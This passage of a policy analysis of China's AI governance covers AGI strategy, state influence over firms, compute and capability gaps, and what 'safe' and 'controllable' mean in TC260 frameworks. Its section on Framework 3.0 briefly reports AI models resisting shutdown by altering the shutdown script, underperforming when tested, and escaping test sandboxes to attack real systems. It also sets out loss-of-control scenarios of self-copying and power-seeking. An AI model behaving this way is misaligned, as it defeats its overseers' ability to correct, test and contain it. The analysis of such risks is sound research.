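Still, the state does set numerical targets for security in other areas. The Five-Year Plan has two security indicators, both binding: grain capacity of about 725 million tonnes and energy capacity equivalent to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal. Nobody has an equally good measure of AI safety, but officials could measure the share of leading models that outsiders test before release, or set a date by which an incident-reporting system has to work. Without a target of this kind, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the condition had not been met.

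Xi asked for the monitoring and emergency system in April 2025, and in October 2026 the Party and the cabinet were still calling on officials to build it. Some parts may exist by now, but these texts set no deadline for judging whether the rest is late.

Other details of the October guidelines support this. Officials whose blind investment causes major losses will face serious consequences, but the guidelines include no similar warning for officials who neglect AI risks. The call for stronger governance of AI and biotechnology is one short sentence in item 15, on market regulation. In the same item, the leadership asks for fewer on-site inspections and more supervision through data. That could work well for shops and factories, where the data is routine, but it would be a poor way to find out what a developer's newest model can do unless the developer had already run the right tests and reported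 the results honestly.

State media tend to present safety as helping AI grow. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) calls the risks "stage-specific challenges" that better technology will resolve. Beijing Review's *A vision for AI development* (2026) praises a legal framework that lets AI "advance rapidly yet reliably". Neither article considers a case where safety would require China to slow down.

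The government can be much more specific about AI risks when it wants to restrict something. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported that on the day of the October State Council meeting, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and gave the public until 15 November to comment.

### The dispute over general intelligence

Nobody doubts that Beijing wants AI in wide use. Analysts disagree about whether it is also pursuing AGI.

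In the DigiChina collection, Kristy Loke argues that Beijing believes it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without racing towards an "elusive" AGI. She connects this to principles Xi introduced in 2020, under which economic transformation and value creation should guide research priorities. Much of what followed supports her argument. AGI appears in neither the AI Plus opinions nor the October 2026 guidelines, and the only percentages the State Council gives are for adoption.

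Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, thinks this reading covers only half the policy. He argues that the Party has told the system both to spread AI and to advance the frontier, and expects each goal to support the other. Wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs bring abilities that no foreign government can cut off. He calls the pursuit of AGI a "top-priority project".

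Much of his evidence comes from below the national level. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and two national ministries, to do basic research on agents with core human cognitive abilities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, was a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared compute, open training data and platforms for evaluating general intelligence. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions that December. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme covering several kinds of AGI, from robots to brain-inspired systems.

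The Beijing institute is the strongest of this evidence, since it has state backing and an explicit research mission. The competitions are weaker evidence. Both had "innovation application" in their titles, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who brought their projects to the province, which looks more like industrial recruitment under a fashionable name.

Johnson's reading of the national texts is weaker still. In its plan for "general large models", MIIT was distinguishing general-purpose models from models for a single industry. Johnson takes the plan as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but a ministry can want general-purpose models without having any view on human-level intelligence. The State Council's benchmark in the AI Plus opinions was the adoption of devices and agents, but Johnson concludes that it "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark.

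The Five-Year Plan, which came out after Johnson wrote, is better evidence for his account. Chapter 12 calls for officials to "explore development paths for AGI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). This wording is very close to that of the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, so a local phrase seems to have made its way into the national plan, much as Johnson's account would predict. The plan also calls for studying whether to build very large computing clusters, which a developer would need to train frontier models.

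Even so, planners use the mild verb "explore" for AGI, while in the next chapter they want China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The AGI clause has no date or funding attached, and the same sentence also covers robots and groups of cooperating agents.

Judging by these texts, AGI is an approved subject of research, but officials have to deliver AI adoption. Johnson is right that Beijing has not ruled out AGI, but the documents don't support calling it "top-priority". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute comes closest to the plan's wording. In the DigiChina collection, she describes policymakers as tacitly supportive of AGI, provided it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She rejects the common assumption that the Party would block AGI for fear of losing control of it. However, a government with a serious AGI programme might not advertise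 it in a five-year plan, so spending and compute allocation would be better evidence than the plan's wording.

What the state wants from AI affects what overseers need to look at. If Beijing mainly wants applications, most harm will appear where people use AI, for example when a hospital system misreads a scan or an AI agent makes a bad payment. Regulators who know hospitals or banks are well placed to deal with such failures. The State Council's formula of 16 October suits this kind of oversight because it has officials set measures by industry and by level of risk (因业分级分类施策).

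A frontier programme can create danger before it has any customers. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can break into computer networks and uses it internally for six months. A check that begins at public launch, as filing does, would come too late, and a hospital regulator would never see the model. Overseers would need to test models during development, make sure nobody can steal them, and have the authority to stop a training run.

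Companies' goals also matter, whatever the state intends. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who in September 2025 called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. The State Council's adoption targets give firms like his a commercial reason to continue, because an agent that can handle a long and unfamiliar task for a factory needs many of the same abilities as a more general system. So even if Loke is right about Beijing's intentions, China would still need oversight inside the laboratories. If Johnson is right, that oversight would be harder to carry out, because a regulator who wanted to halt a training run might be opposing a project that the Party leadership had asked for.

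## How much of Chinese AI does the state direct, and how well does it work?

The Chinese state directs the inputs to AI, especially chips, electricity and some of the funding, much more than it directs research. The leading developers still choose what to build. Officials have mostly intervened in other decisions, such as a company's plans to list its shares, sell itself to a foreign buyer or order American chips. As of late 2026, Chinese models perform well for the computing power used to train them. On most measures the best are four to eight months behind the American frontier, although the largest Chinese training runs are only about the size of the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

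### Absorption or managed pluralism?

Johnson thinks the Party is absorbing private firms into a state project. In June 2025 he argued that the leadership was building a method of innovation that puts long-term strategic goals above the market and can be reused across technologies. He noted that official sources already credited the method with China's progress in Covid vaccines, chips and lunar exploration. In October he added that success with AGI would tie the models themselves to Party rule and shape how developers align and export them.

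If he is right, we would expect state investors to have real control over a firm like DeepSeek and officials to have a say in what it trains.

Yu offers a different description, "managed pluralism", in which the state builds and governs the stage on which several firms compete. In Yu's account, planners place wind, solar and nuclear power alongside computing clusters, in a country with twice the energy capacity of the United States. They also tilt university quotas and funding towards computing and engineering, while provinces and cities compete to build their own parts of the stage. The state gains a lot of influence this way without having to pick the winning company.

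Lin (2026) goes further in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, arguing that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Lin is a former CIA analyst now at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group. He describes about 5,100 AI firms caught in what Chinese commentators call *neijuan* (involution), competition so fierce that it destroys everyone's profits. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. DeepSeek has since made permanent a 75 per cent price cut on its V4-Pro model. In 2025 Beijing launched a campaign against involution, asking firms to compete on quality instead of price. The need for such a campaign suggests that the government does not firmly control these companies.

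### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first took no outside capital. When it raised money in June 2026, the state got a smaller stake than it had wanted. Lin wrote on 4 June that the national AI fund would lead the round. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, the fund had considered leading but invested around $150 million, or 2 per cent of the total. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself. Most other investors had to join a partnership that he manages and keep their stakes for five years.

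Unlike the other outside investors, the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). At a valuation of $50 billion, $150 million buys about 0.3 per cent of the company, so Liang can easily outvote the fund. But a shareholder that speaks for Beijing may have influence well beyond its votes.

Liang also seems to set the research agenda. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. The pressure to change course that Mint describes came from investors who wanted DeepSeek to charge for more of its products. The company has been enlarging its teams for AI agents, which could bring in revenue.

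DeepSeek is still moving closer to the state. It has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies improve how their chips run large models, and Lin says it came to prefer state-backed investors who could offer access to compute. He attributes this more to scarcity than to political loyalty. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Johnson's account would be much more convincing if those institutions received voting rights as well as shares.

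Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, concentrated on fundamental research and efficiency because it knew it "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," according to its president, Yutong Zhang (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That constraint came mainly from US chip controls. Some of the demand for Moonshot's models also comes from American companies. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build one of its agents, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work.

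Local officials readily take some of the credit for companies' AI models. Two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government announced the release in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

Alibaba has large shopping and cloud businesses, so it doesn't depend on a state fund to pay for its Qwen models. The state cracked down on Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators. The crackdown made founders more careful in public, but it didn't set Alibaba's research plans. When the AI boom came, Lin says, the government allowed founders more freedom, and in 2023 regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI under pressure from the industry.

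Officials have been firmest about foreign ownership. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, the first time they had used a foreign-investment security review to reverse a completed acquisition. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that the NDRC led the review. Lin also says Beijing is blocking companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally import, so that they will buy from Huawei instead.

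The evidence so far fits Yu's description better than Johnson's. The state can stop a sale, a listing or a chip order, but there is much less evidence that it chooses what a laboratory trains. State ownership is also a poor guide to the quality of a company's models. DeepSeek reached the front rank before it had any state shareholders. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had many state shareholders when it did so, and it took more than 3 billion yuan of state money in 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release (CAISI 2026).

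### Duplicated projects and idle data centres

Local governments compete almost as hard as the companies do. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments backing rival AI champions with their own money. Anhui's AI plan justifies its investments by citing regional competition rather than national security or Beijing's strategy.

Xi has complained several times about local governments chasing the same industries. In July 2025 he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, a remark that People's Daily put on its front page (Chinascope, *Xi Jinping Unusually Criticized Local Governments*). In August the NDRC, China's state planning agency, warned against disorderly competition in AI (Fortune, 2025). At one of the leadership's annual Central Economic Work Conferences, Xi criticised localities that "blindly chase trends" (translation by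 the newsletter Tracking People's Daily).

Xi's best-known warning came on 20 January 2026, in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders. The Party journal Qiushi published the text in April. Xi told officials not to all rush at once into developing new quality productive forces, follow fashions or throw away the strengths of traditional industries. On infrastructure, he asked them to calculate the return on their spending and to avoid wasting money by building too far ahead of demand.

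The English-language press took Xi's warnings to be about AI spending, which is a reasonable but slightly too narrow reading. In the published text, he mentions AI only as an example of fast technological change, and his warnings apply to new industries and infrastructure in general. The text also lacks the phrase "new whole national system", although press reports in January said he had urged a whole-of-nation approach. Qiushi may have edited the speech, or reporters may have drawn on other remarks.

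In the most revealing passage, Xi warned of a vicious circle in which officials are promoted for their numbers and so produce the numbers that get them promoted (数字出官、官出数字). He also criticised planners who raise each target as it passes down the hierarchy. Both habits are a problem for a system that relies on adoption percentages and counts of benchmark models. Ten days later, in a speech on future industries, Xi asked for stronger central leadership to stop departments from issuing conflicting policies and scattering their efforts. Nine months earlier, he had told the country to use the new whole national system, whose purpose is to concentrate effort.

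Data centres are the clearest case of waste. An analysis in DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan describes local governments racing to build them to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the local grid could power them. The new plan tries to curb such projects and to send computing work to underused centres through a national network. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) also describes idle centres and cites July 2025 reports of a national plan to sell surplus capacity. Xi gave no figure for idle capacity, so its scale is hard to judge.

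China can have idle data centres and a compute shortage at the same time because training a frontier model takes many fast chips working closely together. An idle provincial centre with a few thousand older chips from a different maker is of little use for that. Linking such centres should help more with running finished models than with training the largest new ones.

Robotics may be heading the same way. Investors put 93.5 billion yuan into robots and other "embodied" AI in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who summarises an October 2026 report by a research academy under the industry ministry. But running a humanoid robot costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, far more than most of the workers it would replace, and rental prices have fallen by 80 to 90 per cent since early 2025. The system deserves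 credit for a state academy publishing these figures, although investors had already put the money in.

### Does state investment pay off?

The investment can succeed even if much of it is wasted. If ten provinces back ten companies and one becomes a world leader, officials in Beijing may think the other nine were worth paying for. Lin compares AI with batteries, solar panels and electric cars. Beijing helped create severe overcapacity in those industries and has spent years trying to reduce it, but China also became the dominant producer.

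The available figures for AI mostly measure funding and give little evidence of its effect. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) show that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, overtaking the American share of 38 per cent. The national AI plan came out in 2017, but the timing alone does not establish that it caused the rise. Private and foreign investors supplied a substantial part of the money, and the government's network of venture funds was already twelve years old.

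Lawfare argues for state money on the grounds that private investors are more willing to back an uncertain company if a government fund has already accepted some of the possible loss. Its example is iDeepWise, which won a national AI competition in 2018. The company received over $75,000 in prizes and $3 million in research subsidies, and then an investment from Huawei's venture arm.

The example is suggestive, but the judges presumably chose iDeepWise because it was good, and Huawei might have noticed it anyway. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the company, a researcher would have to compare winners with firms that narrowly lost, over several years, rather than just count funds and prizes.

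The effect of chip subsidies is even harder to assess. When the third phase of the national chip fund began in 2024, American controls had already removed much of the foreign competition that Chinese chipmakers faced at home. If Huawei's AI chips sell well, the cause could be the fund, the controls, the rules against foreign chips in state-funded centres or better engineering, since all of them increase sales at about the same time.

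Spreading government funds across the country helps inland regions, but it isn't obviously good for frontier AI. Lin notes that China's frontier AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of each other, and they constantly recruit each other's researchers. Money for a province outside that cluster may do more for local growth than for frontier models.

### The gap in compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP. ChinaTalk cites this estimate and adds that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model appeared to have passed 10²⁶. A table that Epoch AI published in May lists GPT-4 at 2.1×10²⁵ and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at 5×10²⁶. If these numbers are right, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as the largest Chinese runs. The ratio is rough because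 Epoch labels the Grok figure "speculative".

Chinese models look much larger when measured by parameter count. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). ChinaTalk, again using Epoch's data, lists three more Chinese models above 2 trillion, two from Alibaba and one from Baidu. Alibaba has promised future models of 5 to 10 trillion.

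The two measures differ because of a design called mixture of experts, which splits the model into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them on any given piece of text. A developer can therefore build a very large model while running only a fraction of the calculations, which is useful to a company short of chips. A high parameter count is partly a way for Moonshot to cope with its shortage of compute, not a sign that it has solved the problem. Tom's Hardware reports Moonshot's claim that K3 turns additional compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, thanks to two changes in the model's architecture.

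Such savings can be large. In the same Epoch table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026 after about 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP of training, and scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

That comparison makes Moonshot look a little better than it should, because a later developer can learn from what others have published. It also covers only the training of the final models. Developers use a lot of compute on experiments, and Epoch AI has to estimate that compute separately when it compares the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax with OpenAI.

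Planned spending suggests that the compute gap will last. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026 alone. That is almost two and a half times the cost of China's whole five-year plan for linked data centres, or about twelve times its yearly cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that spending by the large American cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

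The real difference between the countries is smaller, though still very large, because the Chinese plan leaves out private companies and the American figure covers all of the four firms' capital spending worldwide.

### The gap in capability

The capability gap between Chinese and American models is surprisingly small given these differences in compute. Most measures of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. This roughly compares China with the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models and American companies make the leading closed ones.

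Epoch found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier. CAISI's results are less favourable to China. In May, using benchmarks in five domains, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July it found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months on its own cyber index, with Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

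| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figure covers only cyber tasks, so a model four months behind at finding software flaws could be a year behind in biology. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, while Epoch's measure of the general gap grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in 2026.

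Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would bring it close to CAISI's eight. But private tests can overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for general ability, with the upper half somewhat more likely.

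### How much of this is the system's doing?

DeepSeek's rise can't be credited to the mobilisation of April 2025, because it came months earlier, when the national AI fund was only starting up.

Older state policies deserve more of the credit for DeepSeek's success. Lawfare points to a national research programme that has given out $3 billion, with Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, as the second-largest recipient. This does link the programme to DeepSeek, but only loosely, since many countries fund the universities where their founders study. Cheap and plentiful electricity, large numbers of engineering graduates and fairly light early regulation probably mattered more. These helped every Chinese developer, so they are easy to overlook in the history of any single company.

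Other causes lie outside China. American controls forced companies like Moonshot to become efficient, although they also limited what these companies could train. Lin accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training their models on the answers of Anthropic's stronger ones. To the extent that this happened, China's progress came from American models and depends on American companies staying ahead.

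The state has also made AI development harder in some ways. A developer that has to move its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's spends engineering time that an American competitor can spend on the model. The move may help in the long run if Chinese chips improve, but in 2026 it is mostly a disadvantage.

So the state deserves much credit for the conditions in which Chinese AI grew, but rather little for the models that impressed the world in 2025 and early 2026. The next few years will be a better test of the new system, because DeepSeek now has more state investors and builds its models to run on Huawei chips. If the national network is finished, much of the industry will also depend on state-funded computing power.

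### What the pace means for regulators

A lag of four to eight months gives Chinese regulators some early warning. If an American company's closed model shows a dangerous new ability, they can expect an openly downloadable Chinese model to have a similar one within a year, and possibly within six months. Regulators can't recall a model's weights once they are public. The Decoder reports AISI's concern that the shorter lag in cyber abilities leaves defenders less time to prepare, because nobody controls access to an open model and users can easily bypass its safeguards.

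The Chinese state moves more slowly than the country's AI developers. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. Jiangsu took almost fourteen months after Xi's Politburo speech to publish a plan for AI in its factories, and winners of the industry ministry's research competitions have up to two years to deliver. A security tool commissioned through such a competition could arrive several generations after the model it was meant for.

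Regulators who rely on compute as a warning sign will also miss a lot. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026, even those just a few months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk argues that mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are when measured by training compute. Parameter counts are more useful in China, but a developer can keep a model just under any limit it knows about in advance. Testing what a model can do would avoid both problems, provided the tests happen before release.

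Chinese developers are behind American ones partly because they lack compute, which the state is trying to fix with domestic chips and linked data centres. If it succeeds, regulators will have less time to learn from American models before Chinese models catch up, and a Chinese laboratory may eventually be the first to discover a dangerous ability.

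## What do "safe" and "controllable" mean in official documents?

Chinese officials use "safe" and "controllable" for at least five things, and only one of them is whether people can direct or stop an AI system. The other four are independence from foreign suppliers, political and content security, cybersecurity, and ordinary product reliability. Loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside what its developers or operators can direct, correct or stop, entered an official framework in September 2024. By July 2026, Xi himself was asking for AI to stay "under human control". But the documents that describe the danger in most detail are guidance that companies don't have to follow.

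### Five senses of the same words

The terms are unclear partly because 安全 (*anquan*) can be translated as either "safety" or "security". TC260 uses both translations, with "Cybersecurity" in its full English name and "Safety" in the title of its "AI Safety Governance Framework". In the official English text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) asked for AI that is "secure and controllable" and later for AI that is "safe, secure and controllable".

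"Controllable" (可控) is vague in another way, because it doesn't specify who controls what. In "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), it means that China controls its supply of technology. A data centre could be fully controllable in this sense while running a model that nobody can stop. A reader of the translation could easily mistake the phrase for a promise to restrain autonomous machines.

The simplest way to tell the senses apart is to look at the threat and the remedy the official has in mind. The phrases below come from Xi, the current version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (3.0, 2026), and China Daily's translation of a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security.

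| Sense | Official phrase | Threat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from suppliers | "autonomously controllable" (Xi, April 2025) | A foreign government cuts off chips or software | Chinese substitutes |
| Political and content security | "political, institutional and ideological security" (Chen) | Rumours, banned content, hostile propaganda | Filters, censorship, tracing of accounts |
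| Cybersecurity | "proliferation of cyberattack capabilities", 网络攻击能力扩散 (TC260) | Hackers with AI tools | Patches, monitoring, stronger defences |
| Product reliability | "cannot be absolutely reliable", 无法做到绝对可靠 (TC260) | Made-up answers and wrong decisions | Better data and more testing |
| Human control | "always under human control" (Xi, July 2026) | The AI system itself | The ability to interrupt, correct or shut it down |

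Officials rarely separate these meanings within one document. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself. These include models that make things up, attackers who poison training data, and models that deceive their testers. The same category includes, as item 2.1.4(c), the risk that "certain countries" (个别国家) will use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. This is understandable, since a developer that loses access to software updates does have a security problem. But an official could truthfully report progress on "AI safety" after buying Huawei chips, even if the models' behavior hadn't changed.

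Even "loss of control" (失控) refers only in some passages to a system that resists the people in charge of it. The 2025 version of the framework lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. In that case people lose control of information, while the AI may do exactly what its user asks. In the 2026 version, TC260 also applies the word to a single malfunctioning robot in a warehouse or on a production line.

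### From a remote scenario to a principle

TC260 published Framework 1.0 in September 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. It contains what The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes as China's first explicit scenario for future loss of control. According to the framework, nobody can rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

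In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

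The list supports that conclusion only in part. It makes AI a recognised kind of emergency, a status most software doesn't have. But the list also includes network data security, and data leaks are rarely fatal. The term "artificial intelligence security" would cover the mass spread of faked videos as well as a model that escapes human control.

The plan does help explain Xi's wording two months later. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. When Xi asked the Politburo in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, he was using the terms for the middle two. Zhang and colleagues think prevention is the underdeveloped part. They compare it to building codes that stop fires from starting, and much emergency planning to a fire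 escape.

Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that TC260 attributed the quick revision to advances "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small, capable open models that made AI much easier to deploy. The drafters now imagined a system whose intelligence makes a sudden "leap" before it begins to gather resources and copy itself. They also added a governance principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), and an annex on trustworthy AI that calls for ultimate human control.

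Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had shifted from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Regulators rarely publish commentary they disagree with, so this is fair evidence of the CAC's own view. Wang also wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, listed in that order.

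### Risk classes and grades

TC260 sorts risks into three classes according to where they come from:

- inherent risks, from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment;
- application risks, from people who misuse AI and from systems that go wrong in use;
- derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, strained electricity supplies and emotional dependence on chatbots.

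Framework 2.0 introduced the derivative class of risks, which included the struggle between AI and humanity alongside changing attitudes to childbirth. Framework 3.0 spreads loss-of-control risks across three classes. It treats a model that refuses instructions or hides its abilities as an inherent risk, an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own as an application risk, and a final escape from human control as a derivative risk. Each placement is logical enough, but a ministry that divided its work by class could have three offices working on parts of the same problem.

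TC260 has a separate method for grading how serious a risk is, which the classes don't show. The grade depends on where a system is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. Assessors match the safeguards to the grade. Framework 3.0 keeps these three measures, and OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, reports that the framework has five grades, with detailed rules for each industry to follow.

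A museum's talking guide would presumably get a low grade, and a general-purpose agent on hundreds of millions of phones a high one. The method works less well for a frontier model that a laboratory has trained but not released. Such a model may be extremely capable, but it has no public users and no field of application, so two of the three measures point towards a low grade. Its grade would depend largely on how far assessors let intelligence alone raise it.

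Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding, so companies can ignore all of this without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the same of version 3.0 in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But he adds that regulators can use it as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise a company. The framework also guides TC260's work on technical standards. The binding duties are in separate rules, chiefly the filing system for public AI services.

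### Xi, the regulators and the security minister in 2026

In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He wanted countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", which are TC260's categories ("secondary" is another translation of "derivative"). He repeated his 2025 request for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time with a more explicit purpose, to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

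In the next sentence, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which was most likely a complaint about American technology controls. The speech also marked the opening of a Chinese-backed organisation for international AI cooperation, so he had diplomatic reasons to sound responsible.

TC260 in turn borrowed from Xi in Framework 3.0, which came out on 14 September. Framework 3.0 sets out in its preface to answer four "questions of the times" about AI, the same number Xi had posed in Shanghai. Its principle on preventing loss of control repeats his sentence on human control nearly word for word.

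TC260's technical material is far more concrete than his speech. One box describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company, though the last sounds like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. TC260 also worries that AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control. It asks for research on shared rules against catastrophic risks in the same paragraph in which it calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

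Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had raised a similar concern on 1 September, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. She asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack outside systems.

Chen's article appeared in the CAC's magazine on 13 September, one day before Framework 3.0, but its emphasis is very different. He lists six risks in this order: threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopolies over technology, disruption to social governance, and changes in warfare. The list does not include AI systems escaping their operators' control. Chen discusses powerful models, and his Chinese text names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but his concern is that foreigners will use such models against Chinese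 infrastructure.

Under the fifth heading, social governance, Chen admits that existing laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms "frequently lag" (频频滞后) behind AI in practice, which makes it hard to establish effective constraints and supervision. This is quite frank for a serving minister, and it also helps his argument for new powers. He wants faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. The foreign ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, had said in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, which is still some way from passing it.

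Chen's remedies also include much of the mobilisation programme. Lianhe Zaobao reports that they start with the Party's overall leadership, followed by research on chips and software, national data pools and the "East Data, West Computing" network. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen sums up Xi's policy as making full use of the nationwide mobilisation system, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". Chen therefore treats domestic chips as part of the answer to AI risk. This makes sense if "controllable" means control over supply, but it does very little for human control of AI.

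### Catastrophe, regime security or diplomacy?

These texts fit two accounts of the leadership's motives. The leaders may take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, or they may talk about safety mainly to protect the Party's rule and strengthen China's position abroad.

The history of the frameworks supports the catastrophe account. Over three versions, TC260's text went from a speculative scenario to a principle and then to a description of recent incidents, much as one would expect from people who follow the research. According to the anonymous essay in ChinaTalk, both scholars who have lectured the Politburo on AI have spoken publicly about its risks. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, co-wrote a paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. This is modest evidence, because the paper came three years after his lecture and Gao also directs a laboratory with military links.

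The same essay cites a document that the China AI Safety and Development Association circulated at the Paris AI summit in early 2025. The association was set up to represent China in international AI safety work, and one of its goals was to set early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". This language is stronger than any Xi has used, but its audience was largely foreign.

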